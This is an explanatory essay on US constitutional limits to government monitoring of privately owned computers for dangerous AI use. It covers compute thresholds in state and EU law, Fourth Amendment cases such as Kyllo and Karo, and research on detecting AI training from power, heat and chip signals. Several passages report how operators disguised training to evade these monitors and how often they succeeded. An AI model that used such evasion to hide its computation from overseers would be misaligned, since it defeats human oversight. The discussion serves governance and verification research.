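# Constitutional limits on monitoring privately owned computers for dangerous AI use

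## What would be monitored, and which constitutional rules apply?

Constitutional law limits what a government may do to learn how people use artificial intelligence (AI) on computers they own or rent. In the United States the main limit is the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, adds further limits, and Canada and European countries have their own privacy law. Several governments now impose duties on the builders of very large AI models, and some punish the making of sexual images of children with AI. No court has yet ruled on a programme that monitors computers for dangerous AI use, so lawyers argue from older cases about telephone calls, heat escaping from houses, bank records and hotel registers.

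### Three cases

Much depends on where the computer is and who owns it. In one case, a person generates sexual images of children on the graphics card of a home computer, using free downloaded software that runs without an internet connection, and the pictures stay on the disk. In a second, a company trains a model above a legal size limit in its own building, on chips it has bought. In a third, a customer trains a model of the same size on machines rented from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The customer never sees the hardware, and the provider bills for its use and keeps records.

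All three use compute, meaning processing power and the hardware that supplies it. The company and the cloud customer use it for training, which builds a model from data by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, or weights. The home user is doing inference, which is running a finished model to get outputs. A home computer can also be used for fine-tuning, which is training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples.

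Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. FLOPS, with an S, often means operations per second, which is a speed, and writers on the subject confuse the two. For instance, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes the legal limits as speeds, but the limits in the statutes are on the total number of operations in a run.

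### Why governments look to compute

Compute is harder to copy and easier to see than data or algorithms, and Bernabei and colleagues write that more of it in training has generally meant a more advanced model. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, gives the usual reasons for regulating AI through compute: governments can measure it, few firms supply it, and large models require it.

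The computing threshold in American state laws is 10^26 operations. A top home graphics card performs around 10^14 operations a second, so it would need about 10^12 seconds, or more than 30,000 years, to reach it. Ten thousand data-centre chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second at full speed, would take a little under four months. Buying and running that many chips creates records such as purchase orders and electricity bills.

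Inference on one card uses far less compute than any threshold, so counting compute does not help find the home user. The amount of compute also doesn't prove whether a model is safe or dangerous. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an early AI safety bill in 2024, he said he worried that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. Lu points out that a harmful model and a harmless one of similar size can look alike from the outside, which tempts governments to ask for the training data or the model itself as well as usage figures. Most of the constitutional problems begin with these additional requests.

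A government that wanted to find any of these three people has roughly four ways to go about it:

1. **Sensing from outside.** Officers measure what a building gives off or draws in, such as heat, power or network traffic. The leading precedent is *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), on thermal imaging of a house.
2. **Records held by others.** Officers ask an electricity company or cloud provider for what it already knows about a customer.
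3. **Scanning by companies.** A private firm inspects files or activity on its own systems and reports what it finds.
4. **Reports from the hardware.** The chip itself records or transmits facts about its use. Bernabei and colleagues would confine such a mechanism to a few items, such as snapshots of a model's weights or whether a run has passed a size threshold, and keep it away from the training data.

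### What the law forbids or requires in December 2026

No federal statute in the United States forbids anyone to train an AI model of any size. The nearest thing to federal monitoring was an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and told cloud providers to report certain large runs by foreign customers. According to Lu, the draft rule that the Commerce Department issued for cloud providers in January 2024 would have made each report disclose that the run existed, along with the customer's name, address, means of payment, email, telephone numbers and IP addresses. Reporting also depended on whether the model had capabilities useful for malicious hacking, but the draft did not explain how a provider would know. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison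 of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that a June 2026 order created only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to new models. By September, Congress had dozens of AI bills before it, according to Bullis (2026), *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

The states have gone further, though mostly through disclosure requirements. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of such models. Any developer of a frontier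 model, whatever its revenue, must publish a report when it releases the model and must tell the state within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that injures someone. The act is therefore slightly wider than CSIS's reading, which limits it to the large firms. A smaller firm that trains a frontier model in its own building, keeps it there and has no critical safety incident need not tell the state that the model exists.

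New York comes closest to setting a condition on training itself. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same 10^26 threshold, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under the Assembly's text of the amendment (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*), no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement that names its owners and contacts. This is only a registration requirement, so a firm that files the form and pays its share of the regulator's costs may train whatever it likes. Illinois, whose governor signed a similar law on 6 July 2026, also requires yearly independent audits of developers'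 safety practices, according to Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026).

California's and New York's acts do not regulate cloud providers. The bill that Newsom vetoed would have required operators of computing clusters to check who their customers were, but CSIS finds no such duty in the newer state laws.

The European Union sets lower thresholds. According to CSIS, basic duties on documentation and copyright policy begin at 10^23 operations, and heavier ones begin at 10^25: testing the model, reducing its risks, reporting incidents and securing it against theft. The EU's AI Office may also place a smaller model in the upper tier. The law firm Cooley notes that these duties have applied since August 2025 and that the Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The duties regulate model providers and do not forbid anyone to train a model.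 In May 2026, CSIS cited public estimates from the research group Epoch AI that put three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The true counts are probably higher, since companies seldom publish their computing figures.

The law does prohibit some abuse images. US federal law punishes producing or possessing obscene images of child sexual abuse even if the child depicted does not exist, although whether it can apply to private possession at home is at issue in *United States v. Anderegg*. The Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes publishing fake intimate images of real people, including adults, but not generating them.

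In the EU, a ban on AI systems that generate child abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, has applied since 2 December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies to providers that market a system for this purpose, or that market one without reasonable safeguards when such output is foreseeable. It also applies to "deployers" who use a system to make the material. Its preamble expressly leaves providers free to develop the technical capability, so training is lawful even under this ban. Home users may also be exempt, because the AI Act of 2024 excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer. Criminal law would then have to cover them. On 23 June 2026, EU negotiators agreed on a stricter directive, which covers the design and supply of AI systems for abuse images, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's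 *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive* (2026). Formal adoption was due in the autumn.

Of the three people in the cases, only the home user is doing something that American criminal law plainly targets today. The company and the cloud customer exceed a limit, but a ban on exceeding it is hypothetical.

### The Fourth Amendment

The first half of the Fourth Amendment protects people in their "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against "unreasonable searches and seizures". The second half requires warrants to be supported by probable cause and a sworn statement, and to describe specifically the place to be searched and the things to be seized.

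The Fourth Amendment binds federal, state and local governments, not private parties. A cloud provider that reads a customer's files on its own initiative may break a contract or a privacy statute, but it does not violate the Constitution. If officials compelled or steered the reading, courts may treat the company as a government agent and apply the Fourth Amendment to its search.

A court then asks whether a search took place, for which there are two tests. The older test is based on property. *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes a search under this test as obtaining information by "physically intruding on a constitutionally protected area". The Supreme Court relied on this test in *United States v. Jones* (2012), where agents had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car. Entering the company's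 server room or planting a device on one of its machines would easily meet this test.

The other test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a microphone to the outside of a public telephone booth in Los Angeles and recorded Charles Katz placing illegal bets. Under the older cases this would not have been a search, because they never entered the booth, but the Court held that it was. Later courts adopted the test in Justice Harlan's concurring opinion: a person must actually expect privacy, and society must accept that expectation as reasonable. The agents had good grounds for suspicion and recorded only Katz, but the Court reversed his conviction because they had chosen that restraint themselves and no judge had approved the recording beforehand.

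Critics have long called the *Katz* test circular, since what people expect depends partly on what the law lets the police do. If Congress ordered every AI chip to report on its owner, for example, owners would soon come to expect it. The Court considered a similar problem in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). It said that if the government announced on television that it would enter all homes without a warrant, people's lowered expectations could not determine what the Fourth Amendment protects. Judges would then have to ask what people are entitled to expect.

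The home user has the strongest claim under either test, because the law protects the home more than any other place. The company's claim is weaker because business premises get less protection against regulators. The cloud customer must overcome the third-party doctrine, the rule that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily hand to someone else. The 1976 case that the Congressional Research Service cites applied the doctrine to a bank customer's records. Lu argues that the doctrine may well remove protection from figures on how much compute a customer used but should not remove it from encrypted content.

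A search is unlawful only if it is unreasonable. Officers ordinarily need a warrant, with exceptions for such things as consent, emergencies and administrative searches, which are inspections to enforce a regulatory scheme. An independent judge or magistrate issues the warrant on probable cause, which the Court described in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) as a "fair probability" of finding contraband or evidence of a crime. Police with good information about the home user can get a warrant for the computer. But merely training a model above 10^26 operations is not currently a crime in California, so police could not get an ordinary criminal warrant against a company that had done only that. To look inside the company, the state would have to rely on its reporting rules, a civil demand or some form of administrative inspection.

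Particularity requires a warrant to specify where officers may search and what they may seize. A warrant for the disks at one address meets this requirement, but one for every household with a high electricity bill in a city would look much more like the "general" warrants that the Amendment was written to stop, which let officers search at will. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a warrant requiring a company to identify the phones near a crime scene was a prohibited general warrant. The Supreme Court took up the same kind of warrant in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026.

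When officers break these rules, the usual remedy is exclusion, which bars prosecutors from using the evidence at trial against the person whose rights the search violated. The largest gap in this remedy is the good-faith exception. Under *United States v. Leon* (1984), the evidence is admissible if officers reasonably relied on a warrant that a court later finds defective. *Illinois v. Krull* (1987) extended this to reasonable reliance on a statute that a court later strikes down. If Congress passed a monitoring law and the courts later held it unconstitutional, the first people convicted under it might stay convicted. Exclusion also rarely applies in civil proceedings, and the penalties in California's and New York's AI laws are civil.

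People affected by a monitoring programme can sue to stop it without waiting for a prosecution. Baltimore's police once filmed much of the city from aircraft for up to twelve hours a day. Community activists who had not been charged with anything sued, and in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) the full Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with them. Hotel owners likewise won a challenge to a Los Angeles ordinance on guest records in 2015. Challengers must prove injury, however, which is difficult when monitoring is secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared secret foreign-intelligence wiretaps could not sue, because they could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was about to. Opponents could therefore get into court much more easily against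 an open law requiring a reporting chip in every new machine than against quiet requests to cloud companies.

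## What do heat, power and network traffic reveal about AI computing?

A working AI machine gives off several signals that other people can measure. It turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat, because transistors lose a little energy each time they switch. Fans, pumps and chillers carry the heat away, making noise and using more power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, updated in January 2026, computing equipment uses about half or more of a data centre's electricity, and much of the rest goes on cooling. The current in a machine's power cables also creates a magnetic field that a nearby probe can detect. Machines that work together exchange data over a network as well.

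Each signal can be observed from a different place. Anyone on the street can hear the fans and see the cooling plant, and a thermal camera can pick up warm walls or exhaust air. The electricity company measures total power at the meter. Satellites photograph buildings and cooling equipment, and some record heat. SatVu advertises in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its thermal images show when a data centre starts running. An internet provider can log how much data a customer sends, when and to which addresses, but encryption usually hides the contents.

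The network traffic that reveals the most about AI computing stays inside the building. Developers split a large model across many chips, which must constantly exchange results during training. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes training traffic as many medium-to-large flows at once, and inference traffic as small and medium messages that must arrive quickly. Observers need access to the cluster's internal network to measure this traffic. A home user who runs a model offline produces no network traffic after downloading it.

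### Large and small runs

Chips in a real training run work well below full speed, because they wait for data and for each other. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives measured figures for a run on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 chips that lasted 21.9 days. The chips did useful work at 18 to 21% of their peak rate of 2.25×10^15 operations a second, so each managed at least 4×10^14. At that speed, a run at the American threshold would take:

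10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

To finish in 90 days, a company would need about 32,000 such chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, they would draw about 45 megawatts, not counting cooling. That is enough to supply about 36,000 American homes, based on the Congressional Research Service's figure of about 80,000 homes per 100 megawatts.

Newer chips bring the figure down. NVIDIA rates its Rubin chip, now in full production, at 4×10^15 operations a second in the same number format, and fits 40,000 of them into a 100-megawatt site, which is 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including overheads. If Rubin chips also ran at a fifth of their peak, the job would take about 16,000 of them and 40 megawatts. Some developers do better than a fifth. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on the older H100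 chip. At 40%, 8,000 Rubin chips and 20 megawatts would be enough.

The European Union's thresholds are much lower, and so are the sites that could reach them. The table uses the GB300 figures.

| Threshold (operations) | Where it applies | Chips needed for 90 days | Power drawn by the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU, basic duties | 32 | 45 kilowatts |
| 10^25 | EU, heavier duties | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
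| 10^26 | California and New York | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |

A home graphics card draws a few hundred watts, about what it uses for a demanding video game. An hour of generating images at 400 watts uses 0.4 kilowatt-hours, a little over 1% of the roughly 30 kilowatt-hours an average American home uses in a day. The card warms the room about as much as a small heater on a low setting, and nothing outside the house distinguishes generating images from playing a game. A regulator also can't turn to an intermediary company because, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, a model downloaded to a consumer machine does not run on a shared system that anyone could monitor.

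### Finding undeclared data centres

Big sites are easy to spot because they need big cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains how the research group estimates a site's capacity from satellite pictures of its chillers, checked against permits and hardware specifications. Its *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, puts one Nebraska site at 237 megawatts and the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips. It names Google as the owner of the chips but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Outsiders could therefore estimate this site's size without being sure who was computing there.

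Epoch AI looked at sites whose owners had filed for permits. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider satellites reliable for finding undeclared sites above roughly 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. They rely on one open study by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier caught every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A 1-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container. Power records are also less useful for smaller sites, since a steady load of 100 kilowatts is typical of millions of ordinary businesses.

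Based on these figures, an observer would probably find a new site built for a 10^26 run but could easily miss one built for 10^25. Reflection AI's chips drew perhaps 9 megawatts, right at the limit of what an observer could detect. By the company's formula, its main training run took about 3×10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than open researchers, and that owners who actively conceal a site could hide a much larger one.

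Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, and may not easily distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. Paper records can reveal more. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had located the facilities for only 15%. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore propose combining aerial images with suppliers' documents and open sources, then inspecting suspicious sites.

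### Telling training from other work

Once an observer has found a cluster, its power use gives some clue to what it is computing. During training, the chips repeatedly compute and then pause to exchange results, typically about once a second, and their power use falls by around 30% during each pause. Thousands of chips do this together, so the whole site's power demand rises and falls with them. Inference usually lacks this regular pattern because users' requests arrive at random.

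Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular beat of AI training in the electricity supply of a whole site. From five minutes of readings, their program detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators were not hiding them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, whereas utilities commonly store one every 15 minutes or every hour. Among modelled operators who tried to hide their training, the most effective method escaped detection in 13% of runs after a full day. In small-scale tests, that method nearly doubled the computing needed for the same result.

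All the power traces in that study were simulated, because companies keep measurements of real facilities private. The program also detects any regular rhythm, so a large batch of inference or other repetitive computation can trigger it. The method doesn't work for a house, because the training rhythm measured on a single card drawing about 370 watts was only a few watts.

Instruments placed closer to the chip give better results. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering seventeen language models and twenty-five other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not been trained on. The best clue was the weight update, a step that occurs in training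 but not in inference. Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. Detection stayed at 99% or better for three of them but fell to between 48 and 88% for the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule brought it back to at least 98%.

In November, Kimpson (2026) took the opposite approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The operator declares what a chip does, an inspector records the chip doing it, and software flags anything that departs from the recording. On another H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour. The method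 also depends on a correct initial recording, and a faulty one can make the monitor miss undeclared work without any warning. It suits a treaty or a licence much better than a police investigation, because the operator has agreed to admit inspectors.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second over 1,404 runs. They tested nine chip types, from a laptop card to data-centre hardware. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at separating training from everything else, but only 43 to 87% accurate on the hardest disguised workloads. When trained only on home cards, it was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips. The operator controls the software that reads these numbers, so a regulator could rely on them only if the chip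 itself protected them from tampering.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may also become harder to tell apart as their computing patterns converge. Reflection AI's training already combines the two. After its main run, the company improved the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. That stage used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, and for each chip that updated the model, roughly four or five others generated attempts. Generating attempts is inference, so about 80% of the chips, viewed individually, would have looked as if they were serving customers.

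### What the readings can prove

To enforce a size limit, the government would have to prove how many operations went into one model. Power readings put a ceiling on that number. A site that drew half a megawatt for 90 days cannot have performed 10^26 operations on Rubin chips, even at their full rated speed. Investigators could therefore use a power record more easily to clear a company than to convict it. A site that drew 45 megawatts may have trained one model above the limit, trained five below it, or spent the whole time running finished models for customers. To find out which, investigators would need the company's logs, its staff's testimony or the model itself.

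A cloud customer leaves better evidence with the provider. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers could probably work out from data they already hold whether a customer was training a large model and how much compute the job used. Together with billing records, this information might come close to proving that a customer had passed a size limit. But they also found that providers could not check details such as what data went into the model without direct access to the customer's code and data.

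The home user's case depends on what the pictures show. A graphics card draws about the same power to make an unlawful image as to make a landscape of the same size, so police could not tell from outside readings which it had made. They would need the files, or information from someone who had seen them.

Even as grounds for a warrant, these readings would often be weak. If a cloud provider applied Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to 10,000 machines, ten of which were training models, the classifier would probably flag all ten. But it wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training, so it would also flag about 300 other machines. Only about one alarm in thirty would be right, and the training it detected would usually be lawful. A magistrate would need much more evidence to find a "fair probability" of crime.

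Some sensors can reveal the content of a computation. Gargiulo and Kulp cite laboratory attacks in which researchers recovered the design and weights of AI models from signals that the hardware leaked, and others in which they reconstructed text that users had typed. These attacks are much harder to carry out than reading a power meter. A government that used one would be doing something closer to what the FBI did to Charles Katz, whose words its agents recorded from outside a phone booth.

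## Is sensing a building from outside a search?

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government's use of these signals only if reading them counts as a search. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which federal agents measured the heat coming from a house.

### Heat from a house

In 1991 William Elliott, an agent of the US Department of the Interior, began to suspect that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana in his home, one unit of a triplex in Florence, Oregon. Indoor growers usually need powerful lamps, which produce a lot of heat. At 3:20 one morning in January 1992, Elliott and a colleague sat in a car on the public street and pointed a thermal imager at the building. A thermal imager detects infrared radiation, which nearly everything gives off, and turns it into a picture that shows warm surfaces as white and cool ones as black. The scan took a few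 minutes. It showed that the garage roof and one side wall were hotter than the rest of Kyllo's home and much warmer than the neighbours' units. A magistrate issued a warrant based on the scan, tips from informants and Kyllo's utility bills, and agents found more than 100 marijuana plants.

Kyllo tried to have the evidence excluded but eventually lost in the lower courts. The trial judge found that the imager sent out no rays, made only a crude picture of the heat on the outside of the house, and could not show people or activity inside. The appeals court reasoned that Kyllo had made no attempt to hide the heat and that the picture exposed nothing intimate.

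The Supreme Court reversed, five to four. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that police conduct a search when they use sense-enhancing technology to learn something about the inside of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by physically entering a protected area, "at least where (as here)" the technology is not in general public use. Such a search is presumptively unreasonable without a warrant.

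The government had offered two defences that an agency looking for AI hardware would probably repeat. The first was that the imager measured only heat that had already left the house. Scalia answered that the FBI's microphone in *Katz* had also picked up only sound waves that reached the outside of the phone booth. If police could freely measure whatever leaves a house, he wrote, homeowners would be at the mercy of advancing technology, including devices that could one day show everything people do inside.

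The other defence was that heat reveals nothing intimate. Scalia replied that in a home "all details are intimate details". An officer who opens the front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. He added that a rule based on intimacy would not tell officers when they needed a warrant, because they could not know beforehand what a scan would reveal. A crude imager might show at what hour a woman takes her nightly bath, while a much better one might show only that someone had left a closet light on.

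Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, distinguished devices that see through a wall from those that measure what comes off it. He argued that heat enters the public domain when it leaves a building, like the smell of cooking, and that a neighbour might notice snow melting faster on one part of a roof. In his view, the agents had only drawn an inference from facts exposed to everyone, and the Court had never treated an inference as a search. Scalia agreed that inference alone is not a search but held that measuring the heat was, noting that nobody outside could have seen how warm Kyllo's home was that night without the imager.

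Stevens also thought that officials should be free to detect smoke, odourless gases, radioactive emissions and other signs of danger to the community. A regulator who regards unlicensed AI training as a hazard would find this part of the dissent the most useful. Canada's Supreme Court came closer to Stevens's view in a 2004 case about thermal images of a house, but in the United States the majority's approach has since grown stronger.

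In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone-location records from Google. The government had argued that two hours of data were too little to count. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, relied on *Kyllo* to answer that where the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies regardless of the "quality or quantity of ..." the government obtains. She repeated *Kyllo*'s example of the rug and noted that the recordings in *Katz* had lasted only 18 minutes. The government also conceded that tracking someone into a private home for two hours would probably be a search, but said that Okello Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds, since officers cannot know the results in advance. *Chatrie* thus applied *Kyllo*'s remark about quality and quantity,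 which had concerned the home, to records on a company's servers.

### Sensors aimed at the home user

A thermal imager pointed from the street at the home user's house fits *Kyllo* almost exactly. The imager would probably show nothing useful, because a single graphics card warms a room about as much as a small heater. But after *Chatrie*, the government could not defend the scan by arguing that it found nothing. Moving the machine to the garage wouldn't change the legal result, since one of the hot surfaces in *Kyllo* was the garage roof.

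A sensor that picks up radio signals or magnetic fields from a working computer would probably be a search too. Scalia expressly wrote his rule to cover more advanced equipment. He mentioned a "radar flashlight", then a Justice Department project, for detecting people through interior walls. He also saw no difference between devices that send radiation into a house and those that only receive it. A passive antenna that detected a graphics card under heavy load in a bedroom would reveal a detail of the home that officers could otherwise learn only by going in. The answer might be different for signals that ordinary phones display to anyone nearby, such as the name of a Wi-Fi network, but that name does not show what the network's owner is computing.

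In *United States v. Karo* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected an argument similar to one the government might make about computers, that a single fact, such as "a computer is running", is too little to matter. Federal drug agents learned that James Karo and two other men had ordered 50 gallons of ether, which the seller said they meant to use to extract cocaine from imported clothing. With the seller's consent, the agents put a can containing a beeper, a small radio transmitter, into the shipment. Over more than four months, the ether passed through several houses and two storage facilities before it reached a house in Taos, New Mexico, where the agents used the beeper to confirm that the can was still inside. The Court held that monitoring the beeper inside a private home without a warrant violated the rights of people with a privacy interest in that home, although it revealed only that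 one object was there at a particular time.

Ether is a close comparison for AI hardware because, like a graphics card, it has both lawful and criminal uses. *Karo* also held that handing over the can was not a search, since an unmonitored beeper conveys no information. The Court compared the handover to a policeman walking down the street with a powerful microphone switched off. By that reasoning, driving a van full of sensors down a street would not be a search until someone took a reading.

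Officers who leave the street face a stricter rule. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), Miami police acting on an unverified tip took a drug-sniffing dog to Joelis Jardines's front porch, where it sat down at the door, its signal for drugs. Police then got a warrant and found marijuana plants. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the visit, which took a minute or two, was a search because the porch is part of the curtilage, the area immediately around a home, which the Fourth Amendment protects as part of the home.

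In *Jardines*, the Supreme Court said that visitors have implied permission to walk up to a front door, knock and leave if nobody answers. That permission does not cover searching for evidence, and Scalia wrote that most people would call the police if they found a visitor exploring the front path with a metal detector. Metal detectors are ordinary consumer goods, so how common a device is doesn't seem to matter once officers have entered private land. An officer who held a phone's thermal camera against a house, or clamped a probe around its power cable, would be searching the house even if every household owned the same equipment.

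These rulings make it especially hard to scan whole neighbourhoods. The agents who scanned Kyllo's home judged it hot by comparing it with the homes of neighbours whom nobody suspected. If officials drove a thermal camera through a city to look for unusual houses, they would have to measure every house on the route, and each measurement would be a search under *Kyllo*.

An unlawful scan does not always make the resulting evidence inadmissible, however. The Supreme Court sent Kyllo's case back for the trial court to decide whether the tips and utility bills would have justified the warrant without the imager. In *Karo* the Court let prosecutors use the cocaine against everyone charged, because the warrant application still showed probable cause without the beeper readings from the Taos house. An AI investigator who had an informant, a suspicious purchase and an illegal scan might therefore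 still be able to use the evidence found under the warrant.

### When thermal cameras become common

The phrase "general public use" is a weak point in Scalia's rule. He defended it by citing *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), which held that police could look into a fenced garden from a plane at 1,000 feet because private and commercial flights were routine. He wrote that thermal imaging was clearly not routine in 2001, so the Court did not need to reconsider the test.

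Justice Stevens, dissenting in Kyllo, doubted that thermal imagers were outside "general public use". According to the trial record, manufacturers had made close to a thousand units of the agents' model, 4,000 to 5,000 of its predecessor and 5,000 to 6,000 of a competing product. Anyone could rent one from half a dozen national companies by calling a toll-free number. Stevens called the test "somewhat perverse" because it would remove protection as intrusive equipment became easier to get, even though the threat to privacy would be growing.

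Thermal cameras may now be in general public use. Models that plug into a phone cost a few hundred dollars, and electricians and home inspectors use them to find overloaded wiring and missing insulation. A government lawyer could argue that an officer who uses one from the pavement is doing what any member of the public could do.

Homeowners would have good answers. In *Kyllo*, the Court said that using such technology is a search "at least where" it is not in general public use, which leaves open whether using a common device could also be a search. Homeowners could also appeal to the rule's purpose, which was to preserve the degree of privacy against government that people had when the country adopted the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court quoted that purpose in *Chatrie* without mentioning public use, but Justice Samuel Alito's dissent listed a technology's "prevalence" among the things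 the Court has considered, so the point is not settled. Finally, the comparison with flying may not hold, because planes routinely pass over gardens, while people who buy thermal cameras mostly point them at their own walls. If "public use" means using a device to examine strangers' homes, thermal cameras are still rarely used that way.

The homeowner's reading is more convincing, because otherwise a constitutional right could shrink just because retailers cut their prices. Still, an agency that scanned a house with a cheap camera might win in court.

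### Warehouses and data centres

The *Kyllo* rule covers only homes. For other places, courts ask whether society accepts an expectation of privacy as reasonable, and the precedents on industrial sites favour the government. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Court held that taking enhanced photographs of an industrial complex from several thousand feet up was not a search. In *Kyllo*, Scalia distinguished *Dow Chemical* on the ground that an industrial complex does not share the sanctity of the home, and Stevens cited a 1974 ruling that allowed officials to observe smoke from chimney stacks without a warrant.

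Aerial photographs of a data centre's rooftop chillers and hot exhaust are very probably not searches, since these are much like a factory's chimneys. Satellite photographs, which observers mostly rely on to find large sites, should be treated the same way. Thermal images of a warehouse roof are a little less certain, because the Court has never settled how far officers may use technology to enhance ordinary sight. But the *Kyllo* majority drew its line around homes, and the dissenters thought heat readings were harmless even there, so a company that trains a model in its own building would find little support in either opinion.

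A commercial building has better protection against more revealing devices. Justice Stevens, dissenting in Kyllo, criticised the majority's rule as too narrow because the phone booth in Katz was not a home. He would have protected an office building against any device that gave police the equivalent of access to it. A sensor that recovered typed text or a model's weights from leaked signals, as researchers have done in laboratories, would fit that description, and a court would probably call its use a search wherever the machine stood.

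A device that told officers on the street only whether the machines inside were training a model would be harder to classify. The government would compare it to the camera in *Dow Chemical*. The company would answer that nobody can see from outside what a chip is computing, and it would quote *Chatrie* to show that the government is not excused because it learns only one fact. But Kagan's statement applies only where the Fourth Amendment already protects something, so the company would first have to persuade a court that it could reasonably expect to keep its workload private. A firm that guards its training runs as trade secrets would have a fair argument that it could.

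*Karo* is relevant to the many firms that rent space in shared data centres. At the second storage facility, the beeper led agents to the site, but the smell of ether led them to the right locker. The Court found no illegal search there, partly because the beeper had not identified the locker. This suggests that using a sensor to detect that someone in a shared building is training a model is less likely to be an illegal search than using one to identify the tenant.

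In *Dow Chemical* the Court also thought it important that the plant was not right next to a private home. A thermal picture of a warehouse on a residential street would also record heat from the flats next door, so the same picture could be lawful for the warehouse but a search of the flats.

### A detector that finds only illegal computing

The Supreme Court's *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) is the best precedent for a government that wants to scan homes without warrants. An Illinois state trooper stopped Roy Caballes for speeding. While the trooper wrote a warning ticket, another walked a drug-detection dog around the car. The dog signalled at the trunk, the troopers found marijuana, and a court sentenced Caballes to 12 years in prison.

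The Supreme Court held by six votes to two that the sniff did not violate the Fourth Amendment. It reasoned that nobody has a legitimate interest in possessing contraband, so a technique that reveals only contraband invades no legitimate privacy interest. Stevens, in an opinion Scalia joined, explained that the critical fact in *Kyllo* had been the imager's ability to detect lawful activity, such as taking a bath.

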